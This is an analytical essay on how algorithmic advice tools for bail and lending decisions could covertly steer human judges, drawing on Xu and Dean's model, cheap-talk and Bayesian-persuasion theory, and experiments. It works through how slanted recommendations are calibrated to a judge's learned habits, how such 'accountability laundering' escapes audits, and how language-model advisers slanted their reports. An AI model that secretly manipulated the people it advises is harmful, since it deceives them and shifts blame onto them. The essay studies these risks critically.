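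In McLaughlin and Spiess's model, bail looks like a problem with two possibilities, and Chen and colleagues' guarantee would apply to it if judges faced no penalty for overriding the recommendation. But a judge may need to distinguish defendants who would come to court anyway, those who would come if reminded, and those who would flee. The guarantee no longer holds with three possibilities. A tool that reliably flagged the people likely to flee might lead judges to stop asking whether the others needed a reminder.

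In an online fact-checking experiment reported in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026), participants put in less effort when the algorithm's prediction was confident. Yet they gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident about their own information. Fact-checkers don't face a judge's risk of public blame, so the experiment doesn't show that judges would also give recommendations too little weight.

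Agarwal and colleagues found that the best policy in that experiment was to let the algorithm decide the cases it predicts with high confidence and leave the uncertain ones to people who see its full prediction. This is nearly the opposite of strategic silence. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of automating the high-confidence cases. A court that leaves every decision to a judge can't automate those cases, which are also the ones where the prediction is most likely to discourage the judge from looking further.

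## Could an algorithm fully control a judge whose habits it has learned?

A court that has to leave every decision to a judge might still get the decisions an algorithm would have made, if the designer chose each recommendation with the judge's habits in mind. Xu and Dean describe this as a "soft" way to implement an algorithm's decisions, and the first half of their paper works out when it would succeed. They assume a judge with a fixed rule. The same recommendation about the same kind of person always leads to the same decision, and the judge never wonders how the algorithm arrived at it. (The second half of the paper drops this assumption.)

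### What full control requires

Xu and Dean put every quantity on a scale from 0 to 1, where higher numbers are better for the person concerned. In a bail case, 0.8 could mean an 80% chance of coming to court, so the scale runs opposite to a risk score.

The ideal decision, *m* = *f*(*x*), is the one the designer wants, given all the recorded facts *x*. The mathematics does not require it to be fair. The recommendation, *n*, is the number the algorithm shows the judge, which may differ from *m*. The judge's decision is *y* = *g*(*n*, *x*′), where *x*′ is the set of facts the judge considers and *g* is the judge's fixed rule.

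The algorithm has full control in a case if some recommendation from 0 to 1 makes the judge's decision, *y*, equal to the wanted decision, *m*. It has full control of the judge if this is true in every case. One can check a case by listing the decision that each recommendation would lead to and seeing whether *m* is on the list.

This mostly restates the definition, but it shows that a stubborn judge can still be fully controllable. Suppose a judge considers only harsh sentences for murder, whatever the algorithm recommends. If the designer also wants only harsh sentences for murder, and the recommendation can move the judge from one harsh sentence to another, the judge's stubbornness doesn't limit the designer's control.

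Suppose a judge averages the recommendation with his or her own first impression. If the first impression is 0.4, the decision can be anywhere from 0.2 (after a recommendation of 0) to 0.7 (after a recommendation of 1). A designer who wants 0.6 can recommend 0.8, but getting 0.8 would require a recommendation of 1.2, which is above the maximum of 1. Xu and Dean give an example of the same kind of failure, in which the designer wants 0.8 for someone from a group that the judge never treats that favourably.

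The recommendations used in Dane County did not fully control the judge. When the printout recommended cash bail, the judge decided against it nearly half the time. A more alarming score might have changed the decision in some of those cases, but nobody tested one.

### A loan officer who misreads probabilities

People tend to give too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones. They also react more to a change from 99% to 100% than to one from 33% to 34%. To show how an algorithm could exploit this, Xu and Dean borrow a formula that the psychologists Richard Gonzalez and George Wu proposed in 1999:

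*y* = δ*n*^γ / (δ*n*^γ + (1 − *n*)^γ)

It is easier to use in the form of odds:

odds of *y* = δ × (odds of *n*)^γ

Taking logarithms of both sides gives a straight line, so psychologists call the formula "linear in log odds". The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets the curvature. At γ = 1 the judge responds fully to differences between recommendations, while near 0 the judge treats almost everything between "certainly not" and "certainly" as a "maybe". δ sets how favourable the judge is overall and can depend on facts such as the person's gender.

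Suppose a loan officer has γ = 0.5 and δ = 1, and an applicant has a 0.8 chance of repaying, or odds of 4 to 1. If the algorithm reports those odds, the officer acts on their square root, 2 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.67. For the officer to act on odds of 4 to 1, the algorithm has to report odds of 16 to 1, a probability of about 0.94.

In Xu and Dean's second example, a bail judge is more lenient to women. The designer wants a decision of 0.4 for a woman and for a man, so the algorithm says 0.27 for her and 0.64 for him. Curves with γ = 0.5, and with δ = 1.1 for women and 0.5 for men, reproduce both figures. With those curves, an honest 0.4 for each of them would have led to quite different decisions:

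| Person | Wanted decision | Decision after honest advice | Recommendation that gets the wanted decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant | 0.80 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
| Woman at a bail hearing | 0.40 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Man at a bail hearing | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.64 |

An algorithm can always fully control a judge who follows this formula. A recommendation of 0 leads to a decision of 0, a recommendation of 1 leads to a decision of 1, and the decision rises without jumps in between, so exactly one recommendation produces each possible decision. But this result comes from the choice of formula, which implies that a judge who is told something is certain will always act as if it were, whatever the judge thought before.

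Real people don't seem to be that pliable. Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, gave professional loan specialists a yes-or-no signal from an AI model. The specialists tended to follow it if their own estimate of the chance of repayment was between about 40% and 90%. Outside that range they generally stuck to their own view. They behaved more like the averaging judge, whose decisions have a limited range. (Xu and Dean use the formula only as an illustration, and their general condition doesn't depend on it.)

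### Learning the rule from past cases

The algorithm needs the officer's curve to choose 0.94. Xu and Dean show that it could work out the curve from a record of past cases that includes the facts the officer used, the recommendations and the decisions.

Suppose two applicants look alike to the officer, but the algorithm recommends 0.5 for one and 0.8 for the other, and the officer acts on 0.5 and 0.67. The recommended odds rise from 1 to 4, and the officer's odds rise from 1 to 2. Nothing else differed to the officer, so the recommendation must have caused the change, and 4^γ = 2 gives γ = 0.5. The officer acted on even odds when the algorithm recommended even odds, so δ = 1. These two cases are enough to find γ and δ for this officer and this kind of applicant. To learn how the officer treats other kinds, the algorithm also needs enough variety in the facts the officer uses. If every applicant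 over 40 had a job and no one else did, for example, the algorithm couldn't separate the effect of age from the effect of having a job.

Xu and Dean point out that an honest algorithm will often give different scores to two people who look alike to the officer, because it uses more facts than the officer does. The algorithm may therefore not need to create variation by adding random errors to its advice, which would give some people worse decisions for the sake of the experiment. In their extreme example, the officer sees only an applicant's gender, and the algorithm recommends true credit scores, which already vary enough among women and among men.

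In this model, a trial period of honest advice would give the designer everything needed to start steering the judge afterwards, even though the trial might reassure a court that the tool is safe.

This is harder if the judge sees the facts behind the score, as in Dane County. Two defendants with the same recorded facts always get the same recommendation, so the designer can separate the judge's response to the facts from the response to the advice only by relying on the assumed shape of the curve. Changing the rule for making recommendations would solve the problem. Kentucky's 2011 law made such a change, which let Albright measure the judges' response.

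Many judges also make yes-or-no decisions, which reveal less than a number would. If a judge detains someone after a warning, the designer learns only that the warning was strong enough. *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver* (Pan, Tambe and colleagues, 2026) shows that a designer can still learn a fixed habit from such decisions. In the paper's model, the decision-maker knows how the designer produces the warnings but underreacts to them, moving only part of the way from a starting belief to the belief the evidence supports.

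In the paper's example, the decision-maker starts with a belief of 25%, acts once it reaches 60%, and responds to each warning by moving 70% of the way toward the belief the evidence supports. In bail terms, evidence that supports a 70% risk of missing court would raise this judge's estimate to only 56.5%, and the judge would release the defendant. The judge would detain the defendant only if the evidence supported a risk of at least 75%.

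The designer doesn't know the 70% at first and has to find it by trial and error. A warning that is stronger than necessary still gets the wanted decision, but the designer can give such strong warnings to fewer people. A warning that is even slightly too weak doesn't get that decision. The best method therefore starts with strong warnings and weakens them in small steps until the judge stops responding, then repeats the search with finer steps. Pan and colleagues prove that the total loss from learning grows so slowly that squaring the number of cases adds only a roughly fixed amount to it.

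In this model, no advice can lead a judge to detain a defendant if the warning moves the judge's belief less than about 47% of the way to what the evidence supports. Even proof that the defendant will miss court would then leave that belief below the 60% needed for detention.

### Real judges and the fixed rule

Xu and Dean assume that the algorithm knows the ideal decision exactly and that the judge applies the rule without variation. They fairly present their results as the limit of what is possible under perfect conditions, but real conditions are far from perfect. Pretrial tools make many mistakes in ranking defendants, and a fully controlled judge would repeat all of them. Simple rules like those fitted to Harris County's magistrates would also often predict a judge's decisions wrongly.

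Noise also weakens the argument for steering. The model describes stable habits, which do not include the effects of hot weather or a lost match. An algorithm could offset those effects only if it knew about them on the day. A fixed steering rule can correct a consistent bias, but much of the noise would remain.

In the model, the algorithm can also recommend any number, whereas the PSA has six scores and a county's grid has a few levels. If the loan officer's software could show only tenths, a recommendation of 0.9 would lead to a decision of 0.75 and a recommendation of 1 to a decision of 1, so no recommendation would lead to a decision of 0.8. A yes-or-no decision is easier to control in this respect, because the algorithm only has to move the judge to the intended side of a cut-off.

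Private information is a bigger problem for the model. A judge who knows that the PSA gives low scores to people with no criminal history, even when they face serious violent charges, will be stricter with those defendants than the score suggests. A designer who treated the score as the ideal decision would see this strictness as a consistent bias and could offset it with more lenient recommendations, which would cancel out the judge's knowledge.

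*Persuasion, Delegation, and Private Information in Algorithm-Assisted Decisions* (Xu, 2024) models a judge who has private information and a designer who can either decide a case directly or leave it to the judge. Suppose the designer wants detention above a 40% risk, the judge wants it above 60%, and the algorithm estimates a defendant's risk at 50%. If the judge's information would change that estimate to either 20% or 80%, the two agree in both cases, and the designer gains by leaving the decision to the judge. If it would change the estimate only to 45% or 55%, the judge would release the defendant either way, so the designer would rather decide. Xu proves that, in general, leaving the decision to the judge helps the designer only if the judge's information can move the risk from one side of the disputed range to the other.

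Steering the judge has the same drawback as deciding directly. If the algorithm pushes the judge to detain everyone it rates at 50% risk, the judge also detains people whose risk the judge would have correctly put at 20%.

Some field evidence suggests that human disagreement is worth keeping. Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) reports an experiment in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when encouraged to question an AI's recommendations. The officers may have had private information, or they may only have caught the AI's mistakes, but steering them into agreement would have lost the benefit in either case.

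Finally, the judge's rule may change even if the judge never suspects anything. Suppose the loan officer comes to trust the software over several months, and his γ rises from 0.5 to 0.8. The old recommendation of 0.94 now leads to a decision of 0.90, while an honest 0.8 would have led to 0.75. The outdated correction misses the target of 0.8 by 0.10, twice the error of an honest recommendation.

What a designer learns about a judge's habits before the advice begins, or in its first weeks, may not stay true, because advice can change those habits. People may come to accept advice too readily, grow tired of alerts, or gradually learn when to trust the algorithm. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with such changes. In an online experiment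 with 290 participants, reported in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (Benk and Miller, 2026), recommendations also lowered people's threshold for sufficient evidence and changed which errors they made, although their overall performance stayed the same. Experts were just as susceptible as novices.

### Steering to correct a bias

The loan officer is the best case for steering. He wants to lend to people who will repay, and he makes mistakes only because he misreads probabilities. When he treats a 0.8 chance of repayment as 0.67, he turns away customers who meet his own standards. If the algorithm reports 0.94 instead, he makes the decision he would have made had he read 0.8 correctly.

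It's less clear whether the judge who favours women is making a mistake. Xu and Dean note that such a judge may be relying on averages, since women were more likely to appear in court. If the algorithm's estimate already takes gender into account, the judge is counting it twice, and a slanted recommendation corrects for that. But if the judge is lenient because many of the women have children at home, the designer is overruling a value judgment.

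Slanted advice can improve decisions. In *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) made people's final answers more accurate by overstating an AI's confidence. But they accept that this can mislead users and say the method isn't ready for practical use.

A designer may be able to correct a bias without giving false numbers. In Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment, 150 loan officers, underwriters and processors reviewed simplified versions of real applications. Some saw the AI's estimate of the chance of repayment, and others saw only whether that estimate was above a cut-off.

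| What the specialists saw | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| Application only | 68% |
| Application and full AI score | 70% |
| Application and whether the score was above 30% | 69% |
| Application and whether the score was above 50% | 74% |
| Application and whether the score was above 70% | 67% |

A judge who weighs evidence correctly never gains from vaguer advice, but these specialists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own reading of the file. Every message is true, but a "yes" at the 50% cut-off covers every score from just above 50% to 100%. An applicant at 51% is therefore grouped with much stronger ones, which makes the specialist more likely to approve.

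Even so, this was far from full control. The specialists' own reading added nothing to the AI's score in this experiment, so the best they could have done was to follow the AI every time, which would have made 82% of their decisions correct. The yes-or-no signal closed only about a third of the gap between 70% and 82%.

Dreyfuss and Hoong also used past decisions to estimate each specialist's habits, much as Xu and Dean's algorithm does. They calculated that about 45% of specialists would do better with a different cut-off, and predicted that choosing the cut-off for each person would raise accuracy by another 2.5 points. Hoong and Dreyfuss (2025), in *Optimising Signals in Human-AI Interaction*, registered a second experiment that adapts the signals to individual underwriters.

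These specialists earned a bonus for each correct decision, so they and the designer wanted the same thing. The experiment is therefore good evidence about correcting errors, but weak evidence about a designer who wants something the judge doesn't.

### Who answers for the decision?

A designer with worse aims could also use the calculation that corrects the loan officer's error. Suppose the bank wants to lend less in one neighbourhood. If an applicant there has a 0.8 chance of repaying, the bank can get the officer to act as if the chance were 0.6 by having the algorithm report 0.69.

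Xu and Dean worry about an algorithm that its designer presents as a decision aid but secretly builds to manipulate decisions. The designer gets the decisions it wanted without answering to anyone, while the judge appears to have the final say and is held responsible for the result. They call this "accountability laundering". Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021), in *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies*, describe a related problem, "agency laundering", in which people obscure who is morally responsible for results by putting technology into the decision process. In Xu and Dean's version, responsibility seems clear but is placed on the wrong person, the judge.

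Tech Policy Press' *Assigning responsibility when AI discriminates against job applicants* describes a similar problem in hiring, where a reviewer can be blamed for approving something he or she has no way to question. But a steered judge can question the recommendation, and may often do so, while remaining under the designer's control.

In the bail example, the algorithm recommends 0.27 for the woman and the judge decides on 0.4, which is what the designer wanted. To anyone who read the file, the judge would appear to have considered the advice and been more lenient. Courts therefore can't rule out steering by checking whether judges depart from the recommendations, because a fully controlled judge may depart from nearly all of them.

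If the woman then misses court, the judge also appears to have ignored a warning. Kentucky's judges could at least point to a public recommendation from the legislature when they released someone. A judge who is secretly steered has no such defense, and in this case the steering adds to the blame.

Xu and Dean say in slides for a 2023 talk that an algorithm can fairly easily go from aiding decisions to controlling them. That seems too strong for today's court tools, since judges in Dane County and Kentucky often went against the advice. The PSA's published points table also makes control harder, because it gives the same facts the same score whichever judge is sitting, and anyone can check the sum.

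Slanted numbers also fail to match the outcomes. If the algorithm reports a 0.94 chance of repayment for applicants whose actual chance is 0.8, about one in five of them will default, rather than the one in seventeen its number implies. A calibration check would show this if the auditor had enough cases and knew which officer had received which advice. A check that pooled all the officers could miss the slant, because recommendations that are too high for one officer may cancel out ones that are too low for another.

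## What happens to the advice when the judge knows it is slanted?

A judge can run the same calibration check as an auditor. Suppose a bail judge notices that half of the people with a reported 33% chance of coming to court actually come. If the judge starts reading 33% as 50%, the slant stops working. In the second half of their paper, Xu and Dean examine what a designer can still achieve with a judge who reacts like this.

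### Corrections on top of corrections

Xu and Dean begin with a designer and a judge who take turns. They reuse the loan officer's log-odds rule with γ set to 1, so this judge reads probabilities correctly but wants a more favourable decision than the designer. The designer wants the decision to equal the true state, meaning what the full record implies about the person, such as their chance of coming to court. If δ = 2, the judge wants a decision with twice the odds the designer wants.

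At first the algorithm reports honestly. After that, each side in turn adopts the rule that works best against the other's latest rule. For a defendant whose true state is 0.5, the steps go like this:

| Step | Who has just adjusted | Report | Judge multiplies the reported odds by | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Judge (to honest reports) | 0.50 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Designer | 0.33 | 2 | 0.50 |
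| 3 | Judge | 0.33 | 4 | 0.67 |
| 4 | Designer | 0.20 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 5 | Judge | 0.20 | 8 | 0.67 |
| 6 | Designer | 0.11 | 8 | 0.50 |

The side that moved last gets exactly the decision it wants until the other side undoes it. The report falls from 0.5 to 0.11 although nothing about the defendant has changed.

To a judge who knows the current rule, the slanted reports are exactly as informative as honest ones at every step, because each report comes from only one true state. At step 6, for example, only a true state of 0.5 produces a report of 0.11, and only a true state of 0.8 produces 0.33, so the judge can work back from either report to the true state.

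The information would vanish completely only if the corrections went on forever. The algorithm would then report 0 for everyone except people at exactly 1, and the judge would choose 0 after a report of 0 and 1 after anything higher. But if the software shows only tenths, most of the information disappears much sooner. At step 6, everyone with a true state below about 0.30 gets a report of 0.0. After the designer's tenth correction, everyone below about 0.98 does.

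### Why only intervals survive

Both sides in that story are short-sighted, because each responds to the other's last rule without expecting a reply. Xu and Dean then look for a stable outcome, or equilibrium. They treat the advice as cheap talk, a game in which an informed adviser cannot commit to telling the truth and its messages don't directly affect either side's payoff. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model of such games and showed that in equilibrium the adviser in effect reveals only which interval contains the truth. Economists call this a partition equilibrium.

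In a simple version, the designer wants a decision equal to the true state and the judge wants one that is 0.05 higher. Decisions can go slightly above 1, so the judge's preferred decision is available even at the top of the scale. The designer knows each defendant's true state. The judge knows only how common each state is, and both sides know how far they disagree.

Exact reporting can't be stable. If the judge could work out every defendant's true state, a defendant at 0.5 would get a decision of 0.55. The designer could lower that to 0.5 by sending the report meant for a defendant at 0.45. The designer would have the same incentive to misreport nearly every other defendant, and so would abandon exact reporting.

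Blurring the reports slightly doesn't help, because any two decisions that the judge makes in equilibrium must be at least 0.1 apart, which is twice the disagreement. If *u* is the lower decision and *v* the higher one, the designer always steers the judge to whichever is nearer the true state, so only people above the midpoint between them can get *v*. The judge knows this and wants 0.05 more than the true state, so *v* must be at least 0.05 above the midpoint, which makes the gap at least 0.1. A scale from 0 to 1 has room for only a limited number of such decisions.

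The people who get each decision also form an unbroken interval, since their true states are closer to that decision than to any other. At the boundary between two intervals, the designer must be indifferent between the two decisions, because otherwise it would move people near the boundary into the interval with the decision it preferred. When losses are squared distances, the boundary is therefore halfway between the two decisions.

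### Three intervals and no more

Suppose true states are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and each side's loss is the squared distance between the actual decision and the one it wants. A judge who knows only the interval chooses its midpoint plus *b*, where *b* is the size of the disagreement. Write *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on for the boundaries. The decisions on either side of boundary *a*ᵢ are

(*a*ᵢ₋₁ + *a*ᵢ)/2 + *b* and (*a*ᵢ + *a*ᵢ₊₁)/2 + *b*.

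Placing *a*ᵢ halfway between them gives

*a*ᵢ₊₁ − *a*ᵢ = (*a*ᵢ − *a*ᵢ₋₁) − 4*b*.

Each interval is therefore 4*b* shorter than the one below it. With *b* = 0.05 the difference is 0.2, and three intervals that add up to 1 must have lengths of 0.533, 0.333 and 0.133:

| True state | Judge's decision |
|---|---|
| 0 to 0.533 | 0.317 |
| 0.533 to 0.867 | 0.750 |
| 0.867 to 1 | 0.983 |

The boundary at 0.533 is halfway between 0.317 and 0.750, as required. There can be at most three intervals, because four would need lengths of 0.55, 0.35, 0.15 and −0.05, and a length can't be negative.

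The same reasoning gives a general limit. If there are *N* intervals and the shortest has length *s*, the others have lengths *s* + 4*b*, *s* + 8*b* and so on. They must add up to 1:

*Ns* + 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* = 1.

The shortest interval has a positive length only if 2*N*(*N* − 1)*b* < 1. For two intervals the condition is 4*b* < 1, so once *b* reaches 0.25, even two intervals are impossible and the advice conveys nothing. *Feedback Design in the Shadow of Strategic Communication* (2026) derives the same general condition in a model where the size of the disagreement depends on earlier feedback.

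The advice is most precise about people at the top of the scale. The designer wants lower decisions than the judge does, so the judge can't take a low report at face value. A very high report is easier to believe because it works against the designer's aim. The resulting imprecision mainly affects people in the lowest interval. Someone at 0.02 and someone at 0.52 both get a decision of 0.317, whereas a fully informed judge would have chosen 0.07 for the first and 0.57 for the second.

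### What the attempt to steer costs

A judge who knows only that a defendant is in an interval of length ℓ has an expected squared error of ℓ²/12. A fraction ℓ of defendants fall in that interval, so the judge's total loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over the three intervals, or about 0.0159. The designer's loss is larger by *b*², or 0.0025, because the judge's decisions are on average 0.05 higher than the designer wants.

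| Situation | Designer's expected loss | Judge's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Slanted reports, unsuspecting judge | 0 | 0.0025 |
| Truthful reports | 0.0025 | 0 |
| Cheap talk, three intervals | 0.0184 | 0.0159 |
| No information | 0.0858 | 0.0833 |

Steering benefits the designer as long as the judge suspects nothing. If the judge knows the advice is slanted, the designer loses over seven times as much as it would have lost by telling the truth. The disagreement itself adds only 0.0025 to the designer's loss, and the rest comes from information that no longer reaches the judge. The designer would gain if it could commit to truthful reports, but in cheap talk the judge has no reason to believe such a promise.

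The advice is still useful to a judge who knows it is slanted. Advice with three possible messages removes about 81% of the loss the judge would have with no information.

Yes-or-no decisions can turn out much worse or much better for the designer. In the first section's example of 100 defendants, a strict designer wanted even the "low" group detained, and neither honest nor padded marks were an equilibrium. In equilibrium, the marks give the judge no useful information, because the designer would give everyone whichever mark led to more detention. The judge is left with the average risk of 30%, which is below the 50% cut-off, and releases all 100 people, whereas honest marks would have put 34 of them in jail.

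Suppose risks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, the designer wants detention above 40%, and the judge wants it above 60%. The algorithm recommends detention for everyone above 40%. The average risk in that group is 70%, so the judge does best to detain them all. The judge would rather release the people between 40% and 60%, but can't tell them apart from the others in the group. The average risk among everyone else is 20%, so the judge releases them. The designer gets the decision it wants in every case, even though the judge knows exactly how the algorithm makes its recommendations.

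This works only while the average risk in the "detain" group stays above the judge's cut-off. If the designer wanted detention for every defendant above 10% risk, the group's average would be 55%, and the judge would stop following the recommendations. Knowing about the slant therefore protects a judge making yes-or-no decisions from extreme steering, but perhaps not from moderate steering. Xu and Dean's result about intervals concerns decisions on a continuous scale, and they leave yes-or-no decisions to later work.

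### More disagreement means less information

The largest possible number of intervals should never rise as the disagreement between the two sides grows. Xu and Dean write that it is "nondecreasing" in the disagreement, but this looks like a slip, because in their next sentence they write that the best equilibria are more informative only if the two sides' aims are closer. Crawford and Sobel reach the same conclusion, and Sobel states in his lecture notes, *Cheap Talk* (2007), that the number decreases as the disagreement grows.

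Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, give exact figures for several sizes of disagreement. Their adviser wants more than the decision-maker instead of less, which reverses the order of the intervals but doesn't change the losses. With the example above and the 0.25 limit added, the best equilibria look like this:

| Disagreement *b* | Most intervals possible | Judge's loss | Designer's loss | Designer's loss if truthful |
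|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0034 | 0.0001 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.0132 | 0.0148 | 0.0016 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0184 | 0.0025 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.0263 | 0.0327 | 0.0064 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0496 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.1458 | 0.0625 |

The number of intervals falls in jumps as disagreement grows. *Linguistic Indirectness in Public Cheap-Talk Games* (2025) gives 1/(2*N*(*N* + 1)) as the disagreement at which the number drops to *N*, so a fourth interval becomes impossible at about 0.042 and a third at about 0.083. Information also falls between these points. Disagreements of 0.05 and 0.08 both allow three intervals, but at 0.08 the shortest is only 0.013 long and hardly anyone is in it.

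Cheap talk increases the loss by the largest factor when the disagreement is small. With a disagreement of 0.01, a truthful designer would lose almost nothing, and cheap talk makes that loss about 34 times larger. With a disagreement of 0.12, cheap talk makes the loss only about 3.4 times larger. A designer and a judge who agree about nearly everything therefore have a lot to gain from finding a way to trust each other.

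The disagreement between judge and designer can also differ between groups of defendants, and slanted advice is least informative about the groups where they disagree most. Xu and Dean let the disagreement depend on the facts the judge considers, so each group of people who look alike to the judge is a separate game. Suppose a judge wants decisions 0.05 above the designer's for women but only 0.01 above for men. The judge can then learn which of up to seven intervals a man is in, but only which of up to three a woman is in. The judge's loss is nearly five times larger for women, although the algorithm has equally good information about both.

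All of this assumes that the two sides disagree about everyone. In Xu and Dean's log-odds example, both would choose 0 for someone at 0 and 1 for someone at 1, and they nearly agree about people close to either end, so the argument that decisions must be a minimum distance apart fails there. *Pricing for Information Revelation in Demand Response* (2026), which uses a similar game for electricity customers, shows that infinitely many different messages can still carry information if the two parties agree at some point in the range and the adviser prefers more extreme decisions than the other party both above and below that point.

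Xu and Dean deal with this by leaving out cases close to the ends, which they describe as unambiguous, so their result strictly applies only to a court that sees no such cases. If the algorithm also advised on people near the ends, the designer could issue the same reports for other people, and the outer boundaries might move.

Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, found incorrect statements in the original proof and supplied a correct version. Their proof otherwise follows Crawford and Sobel's, and the theorem still holds.

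### Which equilibrium would a court end up in?

The condition on *N* gives the largest possible number of intervals, but any smaller number is also an equilibrium, so the example with *b* = 0.05 has equilibria with one, two and three intervals. With one interval, the algorithm's reports have no connection to the true state and the judge ignores them, which economists call babbling. The judge gains nothing by listening to meaningless reports, and the designer gains nothing by making them meaningful while the judge ignores them. Pennsylvania's judges may have had good reasons to ignore their sentencing tool, but the model implies that a court could also ignore a tool that might have been useful.

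Before anyone knows the details of a case, both sides prefer more intervals. Going from one interval to two and then three lowers the designer's loss from 0.0858 to 0.0258 and then 0.0184, and the judge's loss falls by the same amounts. Crawford and Sobel prove a version of this result under further assumptions. Once the designer has seen the defendant, however, the designer may not prefer more intervals. For a defendant at 0.5, a judge who ignores all advice chooses 0.55, which is close to what the designer wants, while the three-interval equilibrium gives 0.317.

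Several papers argue that the most informative equilibrium is also the most likely one. *Selecting cheap-talk equilibria*, published in 2008, proposes a test that rules out an equilibrium if the adviser, in one extreme case, would rather reveal the truth than give the advice that equilibrium prescribes. In this example, the extreme case is a defendant at exactly 1. If the designer could convince the judge of the truth, the judge would choose 1.05. The designer much prefers that to 0.55, the decision when the judge ignores all advice, and also prefers it to 0.85, the decision with two intervals. With three intervals the decision is 0.983, which the designer prefers to 1.05, so only the three-interval equilibrium passes. The paper's justifications for the test include the possibility that some players are not strategic, or that lying has a cost.

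Gordon, Kartik and colleagues (2022), in *Effective Communication in Cheap-Talk Games*, study a process of repeated best responses much like Xu and Dean's turn-taking. They require strategies to be monotonic, which roughly means that a higher true state never leads to a lower report, and a higher report never leads to a lower decision. Under a standard condition, the process then converges to a single informative equilibrium.

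In Xu and Dean's example, the same kind of process destroys all the information in the limit. The difference seems to come from what happens at the ends of the scale. If the judge always wants 0.05 more, the designer's first correction subtracts 0.05 from every report, and everyone below 0.05 gets the same report of 0, which begins an interval. With the log-odds rule, corrections shrink the reports but never reduce any to 0, so no group forms until the limit.

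Simulations with learning algorithms give mixed support. In *Cheap Talking Algorithms* (Condorelli and Furlan, 2023), two simple programs played the game with six possible true states, one as adviser and one as decision-maker, and each learned from its own rewards. For intermediate disagreements, the programs settled on the most or second most informative equilibrium.

In *The Algorithmic Advantage*, Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026) replaced the second program with a decision-maker who always knows the adviser's current rule and responds to it perfectly. They prove that learning never settles on an equilibrium when the two sides disagree by more than a small amount. In their simulations, with disagreements of 0.1 and 0.2, the adviser sent the same report for all the states at one end of the scale. For the other states, it kept switching to the report used for a neighbouring state to get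 a better decision for itself, so the meaning of each report kept changing. The decision-maker could still decode most reports because it knew the current rule, and both sides did better than in the best equilibrium.

The number of intervals therefore limits how much information stable rules can convey. Rules that keep changing may convey more, but a human judge would probably struggle to track them. Calvano and colleagues expect less information to get through if the decision-maker learns more slowly than the adviser, but they have not tested this.

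### What the judge has to know

Xu and Dean assume that the disagreement is common knowledge, meaning that the designer knows how much more lenient the judge is, the judge knows that the designer knows, and so on. The designer could plausibly know this, since an algorithm can learn a judge's habits from past decisions. It is harder to believe that the judge knows about the disagreement, because a judge may not know who chose the tool's settings or what they wanted. Xu and Dean acknowledge that their paper doesn't explain how a judge would detect steering.

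Too much suspicion also does harm. Suppose the reports are honest, but the judge believes the designer has subtracted 0.05 from each. The judge adds 0.05 to undo the imagined slant and another 0.05 out of leniency, so a defendant at 0.5 gets a decision of 0.6. The judge loses 0.0025, the same as when steered without noticing. The designer loses 0.01, four times what it would lose if the judge believed the honest reports.

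A judge may not need to know the designer's motives to detect a slant, because records of past reports and outcomes can be enough. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found this when they had eight language models play the adviser. Each model saw the true state, its own bias and the scoring rule, then sent one message. The models mostly stated the true state plus their bias, instead of revealing only which interval the state fell in. With a bias of 0.01, 99.5% of their reports were within 0.002 of that sum.

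This is the designer's first correction in Xu and Dean's alternating game, and it failed for the same reason. A statistical reader, fitted to earlier messages and true states, subtracted the bias and recovered the true state almost exactly. The whole loss from the disagreement fell on the models, and telling them to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

When the researchers gave the models the number of intervals in the equilibrium, the best model named a correct interval in 84 to 99% of its messages. But naming intervals usually raised the models' own losses, because this reader had already adjusted to their messages and vagueness only added error. The reader also had the true state for every past message. A bail judge would need many more cases to find a slant of 0.05, because the judge learns whether someone came to court only if that person was released, and the outcome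 is only a yes or no.

The other doubtful assumption is that the designer loses nothing by slanting a report. A designer whose tool fails an audit may lose a contract or face a lawsuit. Navin Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* studies advisers who suffer a loss when they misreport. In that model, advisers exaggerate, and how much information they convey depends on the size of the loss. A published points table like the PSA's makes the expected loss much larger, because a false score is easy to catch.

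## Can a designer steer openly with a published rule?

In cheap talk, the designer can't make a believable promise to tell the truth. Software might change that, because a county can fix its scoring rule before any case arrives, publish it, and let auditors check that staff apply it, much as courts already do with the PSA's points table. Economists call this commitment, meaning that the adviser fixes a reporting rule in advance and the judge knows the adviser will follow it. If designers have this power, cheap talk is the wrong model for them. For yes-or-no decisions, publishing the rule can make steering more effective.

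### The prosecutor's investigation

*Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) studies an adviser who commits to a rule and chooses how much the judge will learn from it. In the main example, 30% of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts anyone whose probability of guilt is at least 50%. The prosecutor wants a conviction in every case and chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but has to report the results honestly.

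With no investigation, the judge acquits everyone. A perfect investigation leads to convictions in 30% of cases. The prosecutor does best with an investigation that returns "guilty" for every guilty defendant and also for three in seven of the innocent ones:

| Per 100 defendants | Result "guilty" | Result "innocent" |
|---|---|---|
| Actually guilty | 30 | 0 |
| Actually innocent | 30 | 40 |
| Judge's decision | Convict all 60 | Acquit all 40 |

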